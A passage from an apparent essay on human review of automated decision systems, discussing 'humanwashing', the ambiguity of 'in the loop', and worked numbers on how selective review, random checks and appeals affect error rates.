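Wilson and colleagues add that the law can reward the appearance of human involvement. If a company's duties depend on a decision being fully automated, the company has a reason to say a person is involved without saying what that person does. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder under the GDPR, but someone still has to find out how often the employees follow the score, which a rejected customer can't see.

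They also think the word "loop" misleads people. In a control loop, such as a robot with sensors, information flows to the controller and instructions flow back to the machine. But a person whose colleagues keep them "in the loop" only receives information. A company can therefore say an employee is "in the loop" when that employee just gets a daily report, and customers may think someone is controlling the system.

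They suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether there is evidence for it. They say the claim is likely to be humanwashing if the person has no evident effect. This is slightly overstated, because a good reviewer of a very accurate AI would also rarely change anything.

Green's claim that there is no evidence of improvement is also too strong as a general statement today, since human review raised accuracy in three of the seven clinical studies described earlier. But the mixed results support his main point, because an oversight rule applies whether review helps or harms and doesn't require anyone to find out which. Selective review could become a loophole too, because an agency could send reviewers one case in a hundred, advertise its human oversight and never check the rest.

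A law could make this harder by requiring organisations to measure and publish how many errors their reviewers catch, how many they introduce, and how many remain in the cases nobody reviews. Those numbers would be expensive to collect and sometimes impossible, as with defendants who stay in jail, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released. An organisation that can't produce the numbers should at least not present the reviewer as proof that the system is safe.

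### Reasons to accept some loss

Even where review lowers accuracy, an organisation may have good reasons to keep it. One is that a model with 98% accuracy last year may do much worse after a recession, a change in the law or an attack on the system.

Suppose the AI's accuracy on the 8,000 easier cases falls to 80% while its confidence stays high. Selective review now leaves 1,887 errors and full review leaves 1,567, which is 320 fewer. But in normal conditions full review leaves 328 more errors than selective review, so using it to guard against this failure is worthwhile only if the AI fails this way more than half the time. A random check of 200 cases would reveal the problem with far less reviewing, because it would find about 40 errors instead of the usual 4. The organisation could then switch to full review. The checks also give reviewers practice on ordinary cases.

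This calculation gives all errors equal weight. If one missed case could be catastrophic, as in the off-switch example with the larger harm, it may be worth having a person involved even though they lower accuracy every day. The calculation is also valid only if somebody checks soon enough, and an AI that trades shares or controls a power station can do a lot of damage before a monthly audit.

Another reason is that someone has to be able to explain and answer for a decision to detain a person or refuse them treatment, and a court may reasonably accept more errors in return. But the person who answers for the decision needs a fair chance to get it right, which the lender's reviewer with three hundred cases a day doesn't have. If the system sent the reviewer only a fifth of those cases, there would be eight minutes for each, enough to read the file. Someone more senior would have to answer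 for the other 240 and for where the lender set the threshold.

Allowing appeals may not lower accuracy. Suppose that among the 8,000 easier cases, half of the 160 people with a wrong decision appeal, along with 2% of those with a right one. The reviewer gets about 237 appeals, and about a third of the decisions in them are wrong, compared with one in fifty among all the easier cases. With the same catch rate and false-override rate, the reviewer fixes 32 errors and introduces 8. Total errors fall from 447 to about 423, because the people affected pointed out errors that the AI's confidence level had not flagged.

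Real appeals would miss some mistakes. People who are ill, in jail or unable to afford a lawyer might not appeal even a badly wrong decision. Nobody appeals a mistake in their own favour, so the court still needs its own checks to find defendants whom the system wrongly rates as safe.
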